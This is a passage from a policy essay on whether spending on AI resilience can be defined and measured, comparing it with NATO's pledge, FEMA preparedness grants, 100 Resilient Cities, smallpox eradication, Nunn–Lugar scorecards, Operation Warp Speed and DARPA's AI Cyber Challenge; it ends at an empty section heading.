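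The summit text mentions protecting critical infrastructure, defending networks, civil preparedness and resilience, innovation, and the defence industry. According to the Atlantic Council's *NATO needs to define the substance of its 1.5 percent pledge*, NATO gave no further detail about what counts. The same article puts 1.5 percent of members' combined GDP at roughly $825 billion a year, about eighty times what donors claimed for adaptation in 2012.

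Each government does its own accounting, and critics soon raised concerns about this. Euronews (2025) listed bridges, roads, ports and pipeline protection as spending that might qualify, and quoted a warning about "creative accounting". The Czech site natoaktual.cz later reported a research institute's concern that governments may be counting spending they did not previously consider military. Bridges are hard to classify here, as they were in Hanoi. An army may need a bridge that can carry tanks, so a government could fairly claim the extra cost of strengthening one. Claiming the full cost of a bridge that commuters needed anyway would overstate resilience spending.

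In July 2026, NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) predicted that 17 of the 32 members would meet the 1.5 percent guideline that year, nine years early, but that only five would meet the 3.5 percent guideline for core defence. Some gap is to be expected, because 3.5 percent is a higher target and armies take years to buy equipment. But 17 countries are unlikely to have raised security spending by 1.5 percent of GDP in about a year, so most of the spending they count probably predates the pledge.

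This may be within the rules, because members promised to "account for" the money and not to increase it, but it makes the 1.5 percent goal a weak incentive. The Atlantic Council had urged NATO to define the categories so that the goal was neither unattainable nor already met, yet more than half of the alliance seems to have met it almost at once. Outsiders cannot easily check how, because NATO's official spending figures leave out progress on the 1.5 percent, as the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) notes.

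### What counts as AI resilience funding

AI resilience has no spending target like NATO's, so funders are under less pressure to overstate what they spend. The nearest equivalent is the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge, which also covers health and lets the Foundation decide which grants count as resilience. But people add up resilience funding, and the totals influence whether they think there is enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such funding and concludes that known investments are small compared with, for example, the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024.

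The three questions that Hattle's assessors asked can be adapted to check this list. Funding counts as AI resilience if it meets all of these conditions:

- The funder identifies people or a service at risk from some kind of failure, and AI could plausibly cause that failure or make it worse.
- The funder states an intention to help them resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to it.
- The money pays for something that directly does this.

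The funder does not have to know what will cause the failure, because a test that required this would exclude protection against unforeseen threats. For example, "keeping hospitals open when their computers go down" would be specific enough.

| Funding | Amount | What it pays for | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation pledge | $25bn | Health and AI resilience together | Partly, but the Foundation has not published a split |
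| OpenAI community fund | $50m | Grants to local nonprofits | Not as a whole |
| Anthropic | $10m | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact | Borderline |
| UK AI Security Institute seed grants | up to £4m | Projects to safeguard societal systems | Yes, as described |
| Microsoft and OpenAI Societal Resilience Fund | $2m | Marking AI-generated media, public education about risks | Yes |
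| TRACTOR, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA | not given | Translating old software into a language that prevents common security flaws | Yes |
| AI Cyber Challenge | not given | AI systems that secure critical software | Yes |

The $50 million is the least convincing entry. The report describes it as support for AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity, and cites OpenAI's announcement of the People-First AI Fund. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations in December 2025 as unrestricted grants, which they could spend as they saw fit. It later gave the remaining $9.5 million mainly to health organisations, including Dollar For, which helps low-income patients apply to have hospital bills forgiven, and Every Cure, which looks for new uses for existing drugs.

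These may well be excellent grants, but they do not help anyone withstand a shock from AI. A few others come closer. For example, the Foundation paid to train local journalists to use AI responsibly, and a community with a trusted newsroom is probably harder to fool with fabricated videos. Such grants do overlap with resilience, but they make up a small part of the fund.

The Foundation itself does not seem to have described the first $50 million as resilience spending. Its update lists AI resilience as a separate area of work. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), which named the recipients of a second $50 million in October 2026, gives the fund's priorities as community services, arts and culture, and local journalism. One of the 163 recipients is a jazz workshop in Nashville that plans to make its concert archive searchable. The safety report classified the first $50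 million as resilience, though its writers had nothing to gain from doing so. The second round also counts towards the $1 billion or more that the Foundation plans to invest over a year, so adding the two figures together would count it twice.

Anthropic's $10 million is harder to classify. Research on job losses identifies a shock and may lead to measures that help workers, but it does not help them directly. However, the safety report's table of resilience measures includes simulations to anticipate AI's effects on society, so someone following that table would probably count economic research too.

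Excluding the $25 billion pledge, the items with a stated amount total about $67 million, and those that clearly pass the test total about $7 million. The list is not exhaustive and is already out of date. SecureBio's $17.2 million grant, which came six months later, would pass easily and is more than twice as large as the passing items combined. The loose counting works against the report's argument that resilience is underfunded, because the gap is wider under the report's own definition than its list suggests.

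### Promotion and side benefits

Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, welcome AI researchers' current attention to resilience but warn against the term "becoming an empty buzzword". They note that technology companies have used it to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation. One possible objection, they say, is that this makes the technology seem inevitable and passes responsibility to the people affected, who are expected to adjust.

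This is a reasonable worry about who should bear the cost of AI's risks, but it concerns how companies talk more than how they classify their spending. Simons and colleagues appear to cite Microsoft's announcement of the Societal Resilience Fund, and that fund passes the test above. A company can use the word "resilience" for publicity and also spend money on resilience. The fund is only $2 million from two of the world's richest technology companies, so its size may deserve more criticism than its name.

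Simons and colleagues also say that resilience is always resilience *to* something, but they think resilience suits problems where nobody can list the possible failures in advance. The two claims are compatible if funders name what has to keep working and leave open what might interrupt it.

Overlap with other goals is not in itself evidence of relabelling, because side benefits are part of the case for broad programmes. DARPA's translation project would be worth doing even if no AI system had ever found a software flaw. Disqualifying programmes for overlap would force funders to prefer measures that are useless unless a disaster happens, which would make little sense for threats that may never materialise.

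Governments can relabel existing spending as AI resilience without saying anything false, because spending for other purposes can also build resilience. The safety report suggests that unemployment insurance could help societies absorb job losses from AI, which seems right. A government could therefore count its entire unemployment insurance budget as AI resilience spending, and the label would be defensible even though the change protected no additional workers.

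To catch relabelling, an overseer would have to know what the government would have spent anyway, and estimates of that can vary widely. According to the blog post *How do we determine what counts as "climate" aid?*, the UN's climate body looked at the early climate money that rich countries provided after their 2009 promise, and anywhere from virtually none to almost all of it could count as additional, depending on the method.

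None of this is a documented case of deliberate relabelling in AI. Simons and colleagues describe promotional use, and the People-First AI Fund is on a list of resilience funding because other people classified it that way. Deliberate relabelling is hard to prove because it requires evidence of what the spender knew. Even in climate finance, the bridge in Hanoi stands out largely because Japan's aid agency answered CARE's questions about it. That answer does not show whether anyone at the agency knew the label was wrong when they first applied it.

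## Have broad preparedness programmes absorbed money without showing results?

AI resilience funding is too new to have shown results, but two older programmes have run long enough for people to look for them. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government began paying states and cities to prepare for terrorism and other disasters, and it still does. In 2013 the Rockefeller Foundation, a large American charity, set out to make 100 cities around the world more resilient, and in 2019 it decided to wind the programme down.

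Nobody has shown that either programme reduced the harm from disasters. This could be because the programme failed, because nobody measured what it did, or because no shock came to test it. A funder needs to know which, because a failed programme should probably lose its money, while an unmeasured one may only need better records.

### The US preparedness grants

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs the grants, which pay for training, exercises, equipment and the salaries of emergency managers. By January 2024 the grants had totalled more than $55 billion since 2002, according to the trade publication HSToday. The Congressional Research Service's *State and Local Homeland Security* (2026) counts 12 programmes, which received about $1.7 billion in 2025.

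An "all-hazards" grant lets the recipient prepare for almost any emergency. Only one of the three main grants is all-hazards. By law the other two must support preparation for terrorism, although recipients can use the results for other emergencies. FEMA officials give the example of a mobile command centre that could also coordinate the response to a flood. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the three grants totalled almost $15 billion between 2014 and 2024, including about $10.9 billion from the two terrorism grants.

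The grants are therefore somewhat narrower than general resilience spending. They are still a useful test of it, because FEMA asks states to assess themselves on 32 "core capabilities", such as search and rescue, public warnings and cybersecurity, and most of these would matter in many kinds of disaster.

GAO has reported the same problem with the grants for most of their history. By 2008 the total was over $19 billion, and *Homeland Security* (2008) reported that measuring the grants' effect on the country's capabilities remained a challenge. In 2011 GAO recommended that FEMA set measurable objectives for each capability, assess every level of government against them and use the gaps to decide where money should go. By 2013 Congress had provided about $41 billion, and GAO said it was still unclear what gaps existed or how much federal money it would take to close them. By 2020 the total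 was over $52 billion, and FEMA had still not carried out the 2011 recommendation, according to GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020). In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed the lack of clear metrics as an issue for Congress.

### How states scored themselves

Until 2017, FEMA collected scores from states and territories, which rated their own capabilities from 1 to 5. The scores improved in some weak areas. Between 2013 and 2017, the share of ratings in the lowest category (1 or 2) fell from 55 to 43 percent for economic recovery, from 54 to 46 percent for cybersecurity, and from 56 to 51 percent for disaster housing. GAO described this as little or no change, which seems harsh for economic recovery, but the scores were only self-assessments.

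Disasters sometimes showed that those opinions were too generous. After the hurricanes of 2017 and 2018, some states, including North Carolina, lowered their ratings for disaster housing because the gap was larger than they had thought.

The ratings are also weak evidence of what the grants achieved. Between 2013 and 2018, states and cities put about 87 percent of $8.3 billion into the broad areas where their ratings were highest, such as coordination and emergency response. Only about 1 percent, or $78 million, went to recovery, including about $2.4 million for disaster housing. The money may have produced the high ratings, or it may have gone to things that states already did well. Officials in New York and North Carolina said they often used it to maintain existing capabilities instead of filling known gaps. Ratings also rose for mitigation, which means reducing damage in advance, although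 mitigation received little of this money. GAO suggested that other federal grants might partly explain the rise.

In 2018 FEMA began replacing the ratings with numbers. A state now fills in the blanks in a standard sentence, for example to say how many chemical spills it could start cleaning up within a certain time. In GAO's illustration, a state sets a target of 1,000 sites in a week, estimates that it could manage 600, and scores 60 percent.

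This is an improvement, because an exercise could check whether the state can manage 600 sites. But the state chooses the target, so it could raise its score to 100 percent by cutting the target from 1,000 to 600, without any new training or equipment. GAO noted in 2013 that recipients were writing their own requirements, and they still do. Because the method changed, GAO also did not compare the 2018 scores with earlier ones.

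The latest audit of these capabilities, which GAO published in December 2025, covers ten states hit by recent hurricanes, wildfires or floods. The table gives some of the states' 2024 self-assessments as a percentage of each state's own target.

| Activity | Lowest state | Median | Highest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating the response across affected areas | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Restoring water service | 7% | 90% | 100% |
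| Search and rescue | 10% | 45% | 100% |
| Moving people to temporary housing | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| Shelter, food and water for animals | 0% | 10% | 100% |

One state reported that it could fully meet 90 percent of its targets, and another reported only 12 percent. The second state may be badly prepared, or it may have set itself harder targets. Readers cannot tell which, because the individual assessments are for official use only and GAO did not name the states. For the same reason, they cannot compare North Carolina's score with what happened there when Hurricane Helene struck in 2024.

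GAO set out to describe federal support and how much capabilities vary, so it did not estimate what the $15 billion had added. The next report in the series, GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* (2026), covers help for disaster survivors instead.

### Senator Coburn's list

The best-known criticism of the grants is *Safety at Any Price* (Coburn 2012), a report by Tom Coburn, a Republican senator from Oklahoma. It examined the Urban Area Security Initiative, a counterterrorism grant for large cities that had received $7.1 billion since 2003. Coburn's staff studied 15 urban areas and collected examples from elsewhere. Officials in Michigan had bought 13 sno-cone machines. Keene, a New Hampshire town of about 23,000 people, set aside money for an armoured vehicle and told the Department of Homeland Security that the town needed it to patrol events such as the annual pumpkin festival.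 Cook County, Illinois, spent $45 million on a video surveillance network that failed.

These examples do not show how much of the programme's money was wasted. Cook County's network cost about 0.6 percent of the $7.1 billion. An underwater robot in Ohio and three other purchases that Coburn lists with prices cost about $350,000 in total. He chose the examples because they looked bad, so we cannot extrapolate from them to the rest of the spending.

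Coburn also says that the questionable purchases were not necessarily against the rules. This criticism is more serious than the example of the sno-cone machines, because an auditor checking receipts against the rules could have approved the purchases. The rules allowed almost anything with a broad connection to terrorism, much as loose definitions let donors count a bridge as climate adaptation. Coburn cites the department's inspector general, who found in 2012 that FEMA had no system for determining how much earlier grants had improved states' capabilities before it awarded new ones.

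Another of Coburn's tests is less fair. He argues that the grants were meant as start-up money, so success would mean that cities needed them less over time. That test suits a one-off purchase such as a radio network, but not staff, whom a state has to pay every year however good they are. FEMA officials told GAO that about half of the all-hazards grant goes to the salaries of state and local emergency managers.

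### Did the capabilities help in later emergencies?

An opening statement at a 2013 hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives repeated FEMA's claim that federal assistance had "clearly contributed" to the gains since 2001, but noted that the agency still could not quantify the contribution. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, similarly complained that a report defending the urban grants said they improved regional cooperation but gave no figure for the improvement.

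Specific cases would be better evidence, and the closest is Hurricane Florence, which flooded parts of North Carolina in 2018. Officials in Craven County told GAO that their emergency operations centre, from which the county ran its response, helped them keep the county's wells running and decide which places, such as hospitals and grocery stores, should get power back first. Officials in the state's Onslow County said that their centre was instrumental in coordinating the rescue of around 700 residents.

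GAO is independent of FEMA and the counties, but here it was reporting officials' accounts of their own work. It did not name a grant that had paid for either centre, or estimate how many people would have been rescued without the centres. These cases therefore show that broad capabilities can be useful in a disaster, but not how much the grants contributed.

It is quite plausible that the grants helped, though. Six states hit by recent disasters told GAO that FEMA grants paid for between 42 and 74 percent of their emergency management staff. Some of this money also seems to have paid for work that would not otherwise have been done. One county official said that without a grant to offset his salary, the county would not have an emergency management department able to do much of the work FEMA requires for disaster aid.

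Florence also exposed a weakness in disaster housing, which had received almost no grant money, whereas emergency response coordination had received a lot. Hundreds of people in Craven County stayed in emergency shelters while travel trailers meant for them stood empty, because of problems coordinating the contractors who had to deliver and prepare them. This is consistent with the grants having built the capabilities they funded, but it is only one storm, and FEMA supplied the trailers, so the failure was not only the state's.

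### 100 Resilient Cities

The Rockefeller Foundation's programme had broader aims. It covered sudden shocks, such as floods and attacks, as well as long-term stresses, such as inequality and poor infrastructure. The foundation assumed that cities cope badly because their departments plan separately and react late. The programme therefore paid for a chief resilience officer in each city, typically for two or three years, and helped them write a citywide resilience strategy. The foundation expected the city to then carry out the strategy's projects with help from outside partners, which would eventually make residents safer.

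The Foundation paid the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, to evaluate the programme. *Institutionalizing Urban Resilience* (Martín and McTarnaghan, 2018) followed 22 member cities, chosen to represent a range of regions, incomes and types of government. It tracked 12 aspects of how each city government worked. The researchers collected data three times between 2017 and 2018 and reconstructed the baseline for cities that had joined earlier.

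At least half of the 22 cities improved in six of the 12 areas. All but one had given a resilience officer a place in the city hierarchy, and departments were working together more. The other six areas, including the use of evidence in planning, community participation, and attention to vulnerable people, were largely unchanged. Twelve cities had published a strategy through the programme. Seven of those 12 cities reported that more than 55 percent of their proposed projects were under way or finished, but these figures were self-reported.

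The evaluation cannot show how much of this would have happened anyway, because it covered only member cities and compared each of the 22 with its own past. The cities that changed most tended to be medium-sized and fairly well off, with stable leadership, such as Rotterdam, Wellington and Norfolk, Virginia. Strong planning before joining also seemed to help. Cities like these might have improved their planning without the programme, although Martín and McTarnaghan found that it had contributed.

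Martín and McTarnaghan did find one clear failure. The programme was meant to encourage companies and charities to develop new services for cities, but the goal of using these partners to advance cities' strategies and projects was largely not met. Virtually all the partners they studied kept the same services, staffing and markets as before. Some gains were also fragile. Two cities stalled and returned to where they had been before joining, and more than a third of all member cities had already changed their resilience officer.

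The evaluation did not measure whether residents lost less in disasters. The team planned to collect its final data in 2021 and report in 2022, when it expected to say more about how changes in government had affected citizens. Staff at similar programmes told the evaluators that building resilience takes 20 years or more, while funding usually lasts three to five years.

When the midterm findings on 100 Resilient Cities came out in December 2018, the Rockefeller Foundation's *Independent Evaluation Finds 100 Resilient Cities Moving Transformation in Cities* welcomed "important progress", but by April 2019 the Foundation had confirmed that it was ending the programme. Planetizen's *More Detail on What Happened to 100 Resilient Cities* attributes the decision partly to cost and the difficulty of measuring short-term results. Planetizen's *Plug Pulled on the 100 Resilient Cities Program* (2019)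 also mentions a journalist's speculation that a change of leadership at the Foundation played a part. The Foundation continued to fund resilience work, giving $12 million to help with the transition and $30 million to a resilience centre at the Atlantic Council, a think tank.

### Why the results are missing

A lack of shocks does little to explain why the US grants have not shown results. The hurricanes of 2017 alone affected 47 million people, and most of the 32 capabilities should have mattered in them. The grants have not been fully tested on their main purpose, though, because no later terrorist attack in the United States has come close to the scale of September 2001.

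The evidence mostly suggests that these programmes showed no results because nobody measured their results. States set their own targets, FEMA changed its method midway, and the agency completed reviews for only 29 percent of the disasters from 2017 to 2019, according to GAO. Those reviews were a chance to compare what states had said they could do with what they did.

There were failures too, such as Cook County's cameras, but these do not show that the grants failed overall. Even a small reduction in disaster costs could have made the grants worthwhile. The three main ones cost about $1.4 billion a year, and FEMA committed $16.6 billion in 2025 for Hurricanes Helene and Milton and the Los Angeles wildfires alone. If the grants cut those costs by about 8 percent, they would have paid for themselves that year, before counting any lives saved, though the break-even point would usually be higher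 because few years are that expensive. Disaster costs vary by much more than 8 percent from year to year, so a saving of that size would not show up in the totals, and better records of losses would not have settled whether the grants were worthwhile. Regular, independent tests of search teams or backup water supplies could have shown whether capabilities were growing.

Researchers did evaluate 100 Resilient Cities, but the funder ended its support before the important results were due. The partnerships had failed by the programme's own standard. City governments changed, though unevenly, and whether the changes made anyone safer is unknown. A lack of shocks is a weak explanation for this gap too, since some of the 100 cities probably had disasters over several years. But Martín and McTarnaghan discussed hurricanes and terrorist attacks mainly as events that might make a city take resilience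 more seriously, rather than as chances to see whether it coped better.

The criticism that broad programmes absorb money without showing results is fair for the US grants, which Congress kept funding without knowing what they had achieved. It is less fair for 100 Resilient Cities, which showed some early results. Rockefeller ended its funding without knowing what the programme had achieved, before it could show the most important results.

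### How far this carries over to AI

AI resilience programmes are much younger than the US preparedness grants. Those grants had been running for about six years when GAO reported in 2008 that measuring their effect remained a challenge, while the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme has barely begun. At least one of the foundation's grants, to SecureBio, has also started better, with a published baseline and a dated target. The US grants lacked these for years, and the Urban Institute had to reconstruct some of its baselines.

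AI resilience spending is also much smaller so far. The Foundation was finalising about $130 million in first grants, which is about a quarter of one percent of what FEMA has awarded since 2002. But it has pledged $25 billion to health and AI resilience together, almost half of FEMA's total. Habits such as letting recipients define success do little harm in the first grants, but could become expensive if that money arrives.

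The biggest difference is that most of the money comes from philanthropy. A foundation doesn't need votes, so it can pay for preparedness that voters might not reward. It can also stop abruptly, as Rockefeller did. The public knows about the sno-cone machines because auditors and a senator's staff could ask for records of public spending. No public auditor routinely checks whether a private foundation's programmes work, though Rockefeller chose to commission its own evaluation and let the researchers publish unflattering findings.

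The lesson about discretion probably applies best to AI resilience. The US grants let recipients decide what to build, and many used the money to maintain what they already had. After about 15 years, 46 percent of states' cybersecurity ratings were still in the lowest category, and officials in New York and Texas said governments often could not afford to hire skilled staff. Congress has since created a separate cybersecurity grant for states and localities, worth about $92 million in 2025. Cybersecurity is also one of the OpenAI Foundation's priorities. If the foundation gives broad grants to water utilities or hospitals with equally few conditions, recipients may well spend them on what they already do, especially if they are short of money for salaries.

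## Do threat-specific programmes have clearer milestones?

Threat-specific programmes usually have clearer milestones than the US preparedness grants, because they have something definite to count, such as missiles, vaccine doses or software flaws. But most of these milestones record what a programme delivered, and a programme can deliver everything it promised without making anyone much safer. The smallpox campaign is the main exception, because it aimed to end the disease and people could check whether it had.

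The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme seems to draw on the smallpox campaign. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, reports that Zaremba, who leads the programme, is using *House on Fire*, the epidemiologist William Foege's memoir of the campaign, as a guidebook. Some of what the campaign did would carry over to AI resilience quite well, but its most famous part, counting down to zero cases, mostly would not.

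### Smallpox

In 1966 the World Health Assembly, the World Health Organization's governing body, set a goal of eradicating smallpox by December 1976, according to BioProcess International's *30th Anniversary of Smallpox Eradication*. An estimated 10 to 15 million people in 44 countries caught the disease in 1967, according to *Smallpox eradication* (1977). By December 1976 health workers knew of only two active cases. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, about ten months after the deadline. The programme cost about $23 million a year, two thirds of it paid by the countries that still had smallpox, according to a case study published by Jones and Bartlett.

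The campaign also had delivery targets. WHO wanted vaccinators to reach at least 80 percent of the population in every area, and at least 95 percent of first-time vaccinations to "take", meaning that they had visibly worked. Independent teams checked a sample of people soon after each local campaign. The 80 percent figure had no epidemiological basis, and planners chose it because they thought a well-run programme could achieve it, according to *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967–1980*, a chapter of WHO's history of the campaign.

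WHO's handbook for field staff treated vaccination rates as a check on quality and made the presence or absence of smallpox the ultimate test, because a country could vaccinate 80 percent of its people and still have outbreaks. A country with poor reporting could also have outbreaks and not know it, so the campaign needed surveillance, which meant collecting reports from every clinic and hospital and investigating each reported case at once. Few health officials were used to measuring their success, and many had never asked whether their vaccine worked or had been stored properly.

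WHO's definition of eradication changed in the same direction. In 1962 its Director-General suggested that a country could consider smallpox eradicated if it had no cases for three years after completing a satisfactory vaccination programme. From 1967 WHO's experts dropped vaccination from the definition and asked for at least two years without a known case in a country that was actively looking for cases. *The Certification of Eradication*, another chapter of the same history, explains why two years was long enough. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers found new outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after they thought transmission had stopped, well short of two years.

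WHO then had to convince governments that they could safely stop vaccinating, and it realised that people might not trust its word. Each country wrote a detailed report on how it had eliminated smallpox and how well it could detect new cases. A commission of experts independent of both the country and WHO then visited wherever it thought necessary and judged whether the surveillance would have caught any cases. Health workers also surveyed people for pockmarks, kept registers of rumoured cases and offered rewards for reports. WHO took special measures of this kind in 79 countries before its 155 member states accepted, on 8 May 1980, that smallpox was gone.

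This procedure worked because people who could pass on smallpox had a visible rash, the virus had no animal host, and it did not lie dormant in people who had recovered. Scientists had hoped to eradicate yellow fever too, but gave up in the 1930s after realising that the virus also lived in animals. A yellow fever programme is just as threat-specific as a smallpox programme, but it could not have ended in eradication.

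Even the smallpox milestone covered only part of the risk. WHO certified that natural transmission had stopped, but did not require proof that every laboratory had destroyed its virus stocks, because nobody could check every freezer in the world. In 1978, almost a year after the last natural case, people in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox in an outbreak associated with a university laboratory that worked with the virus. Certification is therefore weak evidence about the risk of deliberate or accidental release, which is closer to what funders of AI resilience worry about.

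Zaremba could most easily copy the campaign's independent inspectors and its willingness to demote a target that turned out to be a poor guide. The Foundation could also copy the campaign's emphasis on surveillance, as its grant to SecureBio arguably does. But it cannot measure progress by a falling count of engineered pandemics, because there have been none.

### Missiles, chemical weapons and borders

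After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States paid to secure and destroy weapons in the successor states through the Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) programme, often called Nunn–Lugar after the two senators behind it. These are some of the figures from the one-page *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), published by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which managed the work. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes this edition as the final update.

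| Weapons | Amount around 1994 | Removed by May 2013 | Target for 2018 | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 | 82% |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 | 72% |
| Mobile missile launchers destroyed | 442 | 197 | 359 | 55% |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 | 100% |
| Chemical weapons agent destroyed (tonnes) | 39,986 | 4,128 | 5,477 | 75% |

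DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* has nearly everything that the US preparedness grants lacked, including a baseline, a dated target and an easily understood unit. In the 2012 scorecard, the target for intercontinental missiles was 1,041 by 2017, and the programme had destroyed 902 of them, or 87 percent. By May 2013 it had destroyed 24 more, but DTRA had raised the target, so the percentage fell to 72. US states could also change their scores by changing their targets, but readers of the scorecard could see the raw numbers and work out why the percentage had fallen.

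The percentages still depend on what DTRA decided to count. It planned to help destroy only about a seventh of Russia's chemical weapons agent, because it was supporting a single destruction plant there. By May 2013 the programme had helped destroy 75 percent of its target amount, or about 10 percent of the original stockpile.

Destroying a missile is an output, but it is closer to reduced risk than most outputs, because nobody can launch or steal a missile that no longer exists. How much this reduced risk depends on the chance that someone would have used the missile, and on whether Russia would have scrapped it anyway. The scorecard includes neither, and both would be hard to estimate.

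The National Academy of Sciences' *Improving Metrics for the Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2012) reviewed how the Defense Department measured the wider programme. By then the department was also training border guards and helping other countries detect and diagnose dangerous diseases, whether natural or deliberate. These activities are closer to general resilience. The review judged the department's measures for eliminating weapons reasonable, but its measures for the newer work only a reasonable starting point.

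The committee's distinction between direct and proxy measures helps explain this. A direct measure tracks the objective itself, such as the number of missiles dismantled, while a proxy tracks something related to it, as cholesterol does for heart disease. The department could count the border guards it had trained, but it acknowledged that it needed better evidence that training changed what they did. It also could not know how many illegal shipments got past them. It cited Ukraine's seizure of smuggled frozen chicken legs as one example of success. The committee thought there was a strong case that this mattered, since guards who catch smuggled chicken may also catch smuggled weapons materials, but the department had not made that case.

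This may be the fairest comparison available between narrow and broad work, because both had the same department and overseers. It is still imperfect, because eliminating weapons was the older part of the programme and had an end point, whereas a country can always get better at guarding its borders.

The National Academy of Sciences committee warned that even good measures "cannot measure something that does not happen", such as an attack that a programme prevented. Researchers sometimes partly addressed this problem by asking people about their intentions. One team surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists, about 20 percent of whom said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. The team concluded that Western assistance significantly reduced this willingness. Willingness is closer to an outcome than the number of scientists who received grants,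 but people may not answer honestly, as the committee noted of surveys in general.

### Vaccine doses

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to speed up the development and production of COVID-19 vaccines. It had committed at least $20 billion by March 2021, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). The programme's milestone seemed clear because it included a number and a date: 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with initial doses available by January 2021. In February 2021, GAO reported that the programme had not yet met its production goal.

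Whether the programme missed its deadline depends on how you read the goal. It had distributed about 12.4 million doses by 30 December 2020, which met the goal if the date applied only to the initial doses but fell far short if it applied to all 300 million. *GAO* (Craven, 2021), a news article about the audit, takes the second view and reports that companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January, about a fifth of the total.

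The delay was visible within weeks, though, because everyone was counting doses. GAO noted that of the 12.4 million doses distributed by the end of December, health workers had given only about 2.8 million, or 23 percent. By 27 March they had given 147.8 million of the 180.6 million distributed, or 82 percent. Giving doses matters more than distributing them, because a dose protects people only once it is given.

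Counting vaccinations is much more informative than counting trained border guards. Clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccines had already compared vaccinated people with unvaccinated ones, so epidemiologists could estimate how much illness a given number of vaccinations would prevent. The need for the vaccines was also clear, because more than 545,000 people in the United States had died of the disease by late March 2021. Programmes that prepare for a future engineered pathogen have neither trial results like these nor certainty that the threat will arrive.

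### Software flaws

Software security is the part of AI resilience where funders can most easily count results. Between 2023 and 2025 DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build AI systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. In the final, systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours examining widely used open-source programs. The organisers had planted flaws in the programs, so they knew what there was to find.

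According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and fixed 43 (68 percent), up from 37 and 25 percent in the semi-final a year earlier. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote fixes for 11. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, which raised both percentages without any change in what the systems did.

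The improvement since the semi-final is probably real, but the two rounds had different rules. In the semi-final, a team could submit a fix only for a flaw it had found itself. The organisers relaxed this rule for the final because it had penalised systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them.

DARPA also gave an average cost of about $152 per competition task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost per success of any kind, including showing that a flaw exists, fixing it, judging someone else's bug report, or grouping related findings, so it is not the cost of fixing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and AI models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they fixed. That overstates what one team would need, since seven teams were often working on the same flaws and some of the money went on finding real ones. But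 it leaves out the cost of building the systems and the $8.5 million in prizes for the top three teams.

In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what the scores measured. Many of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, so they had some reason to be generous. Under laboratory conditions, a standard fuzzer, which feeds software huge numbers of inputs until something breaks, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws by itself. An ordinary AI coding assistant, given proof of each flaw, fixed 33.

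They concluded that a system that reliably applied such basic techniques would have ranked in the top three. Some of the competing systems stopped working partway through the final, and the winner built much of its lead by staying online. This is useful to know because a tool that crashes would not help a water utility. But someone who saw only the 86 percent might think the competition had mainly tested how sophisticated the systems were.

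Zhang and colleagues also checked their own tools' fixes by hand, because a fix can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. This took two person-weeks for flaws whose locations the organisers already knew. A funder that paid for each fix that passed an automatic test would therefore risk paying for some that do not work.

#### From the competition to real systems

After the final, DARPA offered the teams another $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software. By the time this ended in March 2026, they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This is better evidence of usefulness than the competition results, because these flaws could have harmed real people. However, the percentage of flaws found cannot be calculated, because nobody knows how many those projects contained.

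Finding a flaw doesn't make anyone safer until someone writes a correct fix, the project accepts it, and the people who run the software install it. Infrastructure operators have also been slow to adopt the tools. Theori, the team that finished third, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had agreements with fewer than five operators. Some operators did not understand how the tools would work on their systems, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others wanted to use the tools but could not get permission.

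Many of these operators also use software unlike the competition's. The final used C and Java, and teams could read the source code. Medical devices typically run on binary code, which is much harder for AI systems to interpret, so Trail of Bits, the second-placed team, worked with the US health department to build a new system to examine them. The partnership has reportedly fixed many flaws. Andrew Carney, who ran the competition for DARPA, points out that fixing open-source software also helps operators who never use the tools, because their suppliers build that software into their products. This seems right, though it would be hard to measure how many operators benefit.

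In 2026 the leading AI companies began to offer something similar. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find serious software flaws and that the company considered too dangerous to release publicly. OpenAI has a comparable tool. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on such a model and get very uninformative results. His firm makes a free alternative, so he is not neutral, but he has identified a problem with counting flaws, since a programme can raise its total by reporting trivial ones. The number of serious flaws that operators have removed from their systems would be a better milestone, although it would take longer to collect.

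DNA synthesis screening would have similar milestones. A funder could track the share of synthetic DNA companies that screen their orders, or the share of all orders that are screened, and set a date for reaching a given level. Both are measures of output. Calculating the share of orders would require knowing how many went to companies that do not report any. Even complete screening would not reveal how many rejected customers meant harm, just as the Defense Department could not know what its border guards had prevented.

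### Failures with and without a target

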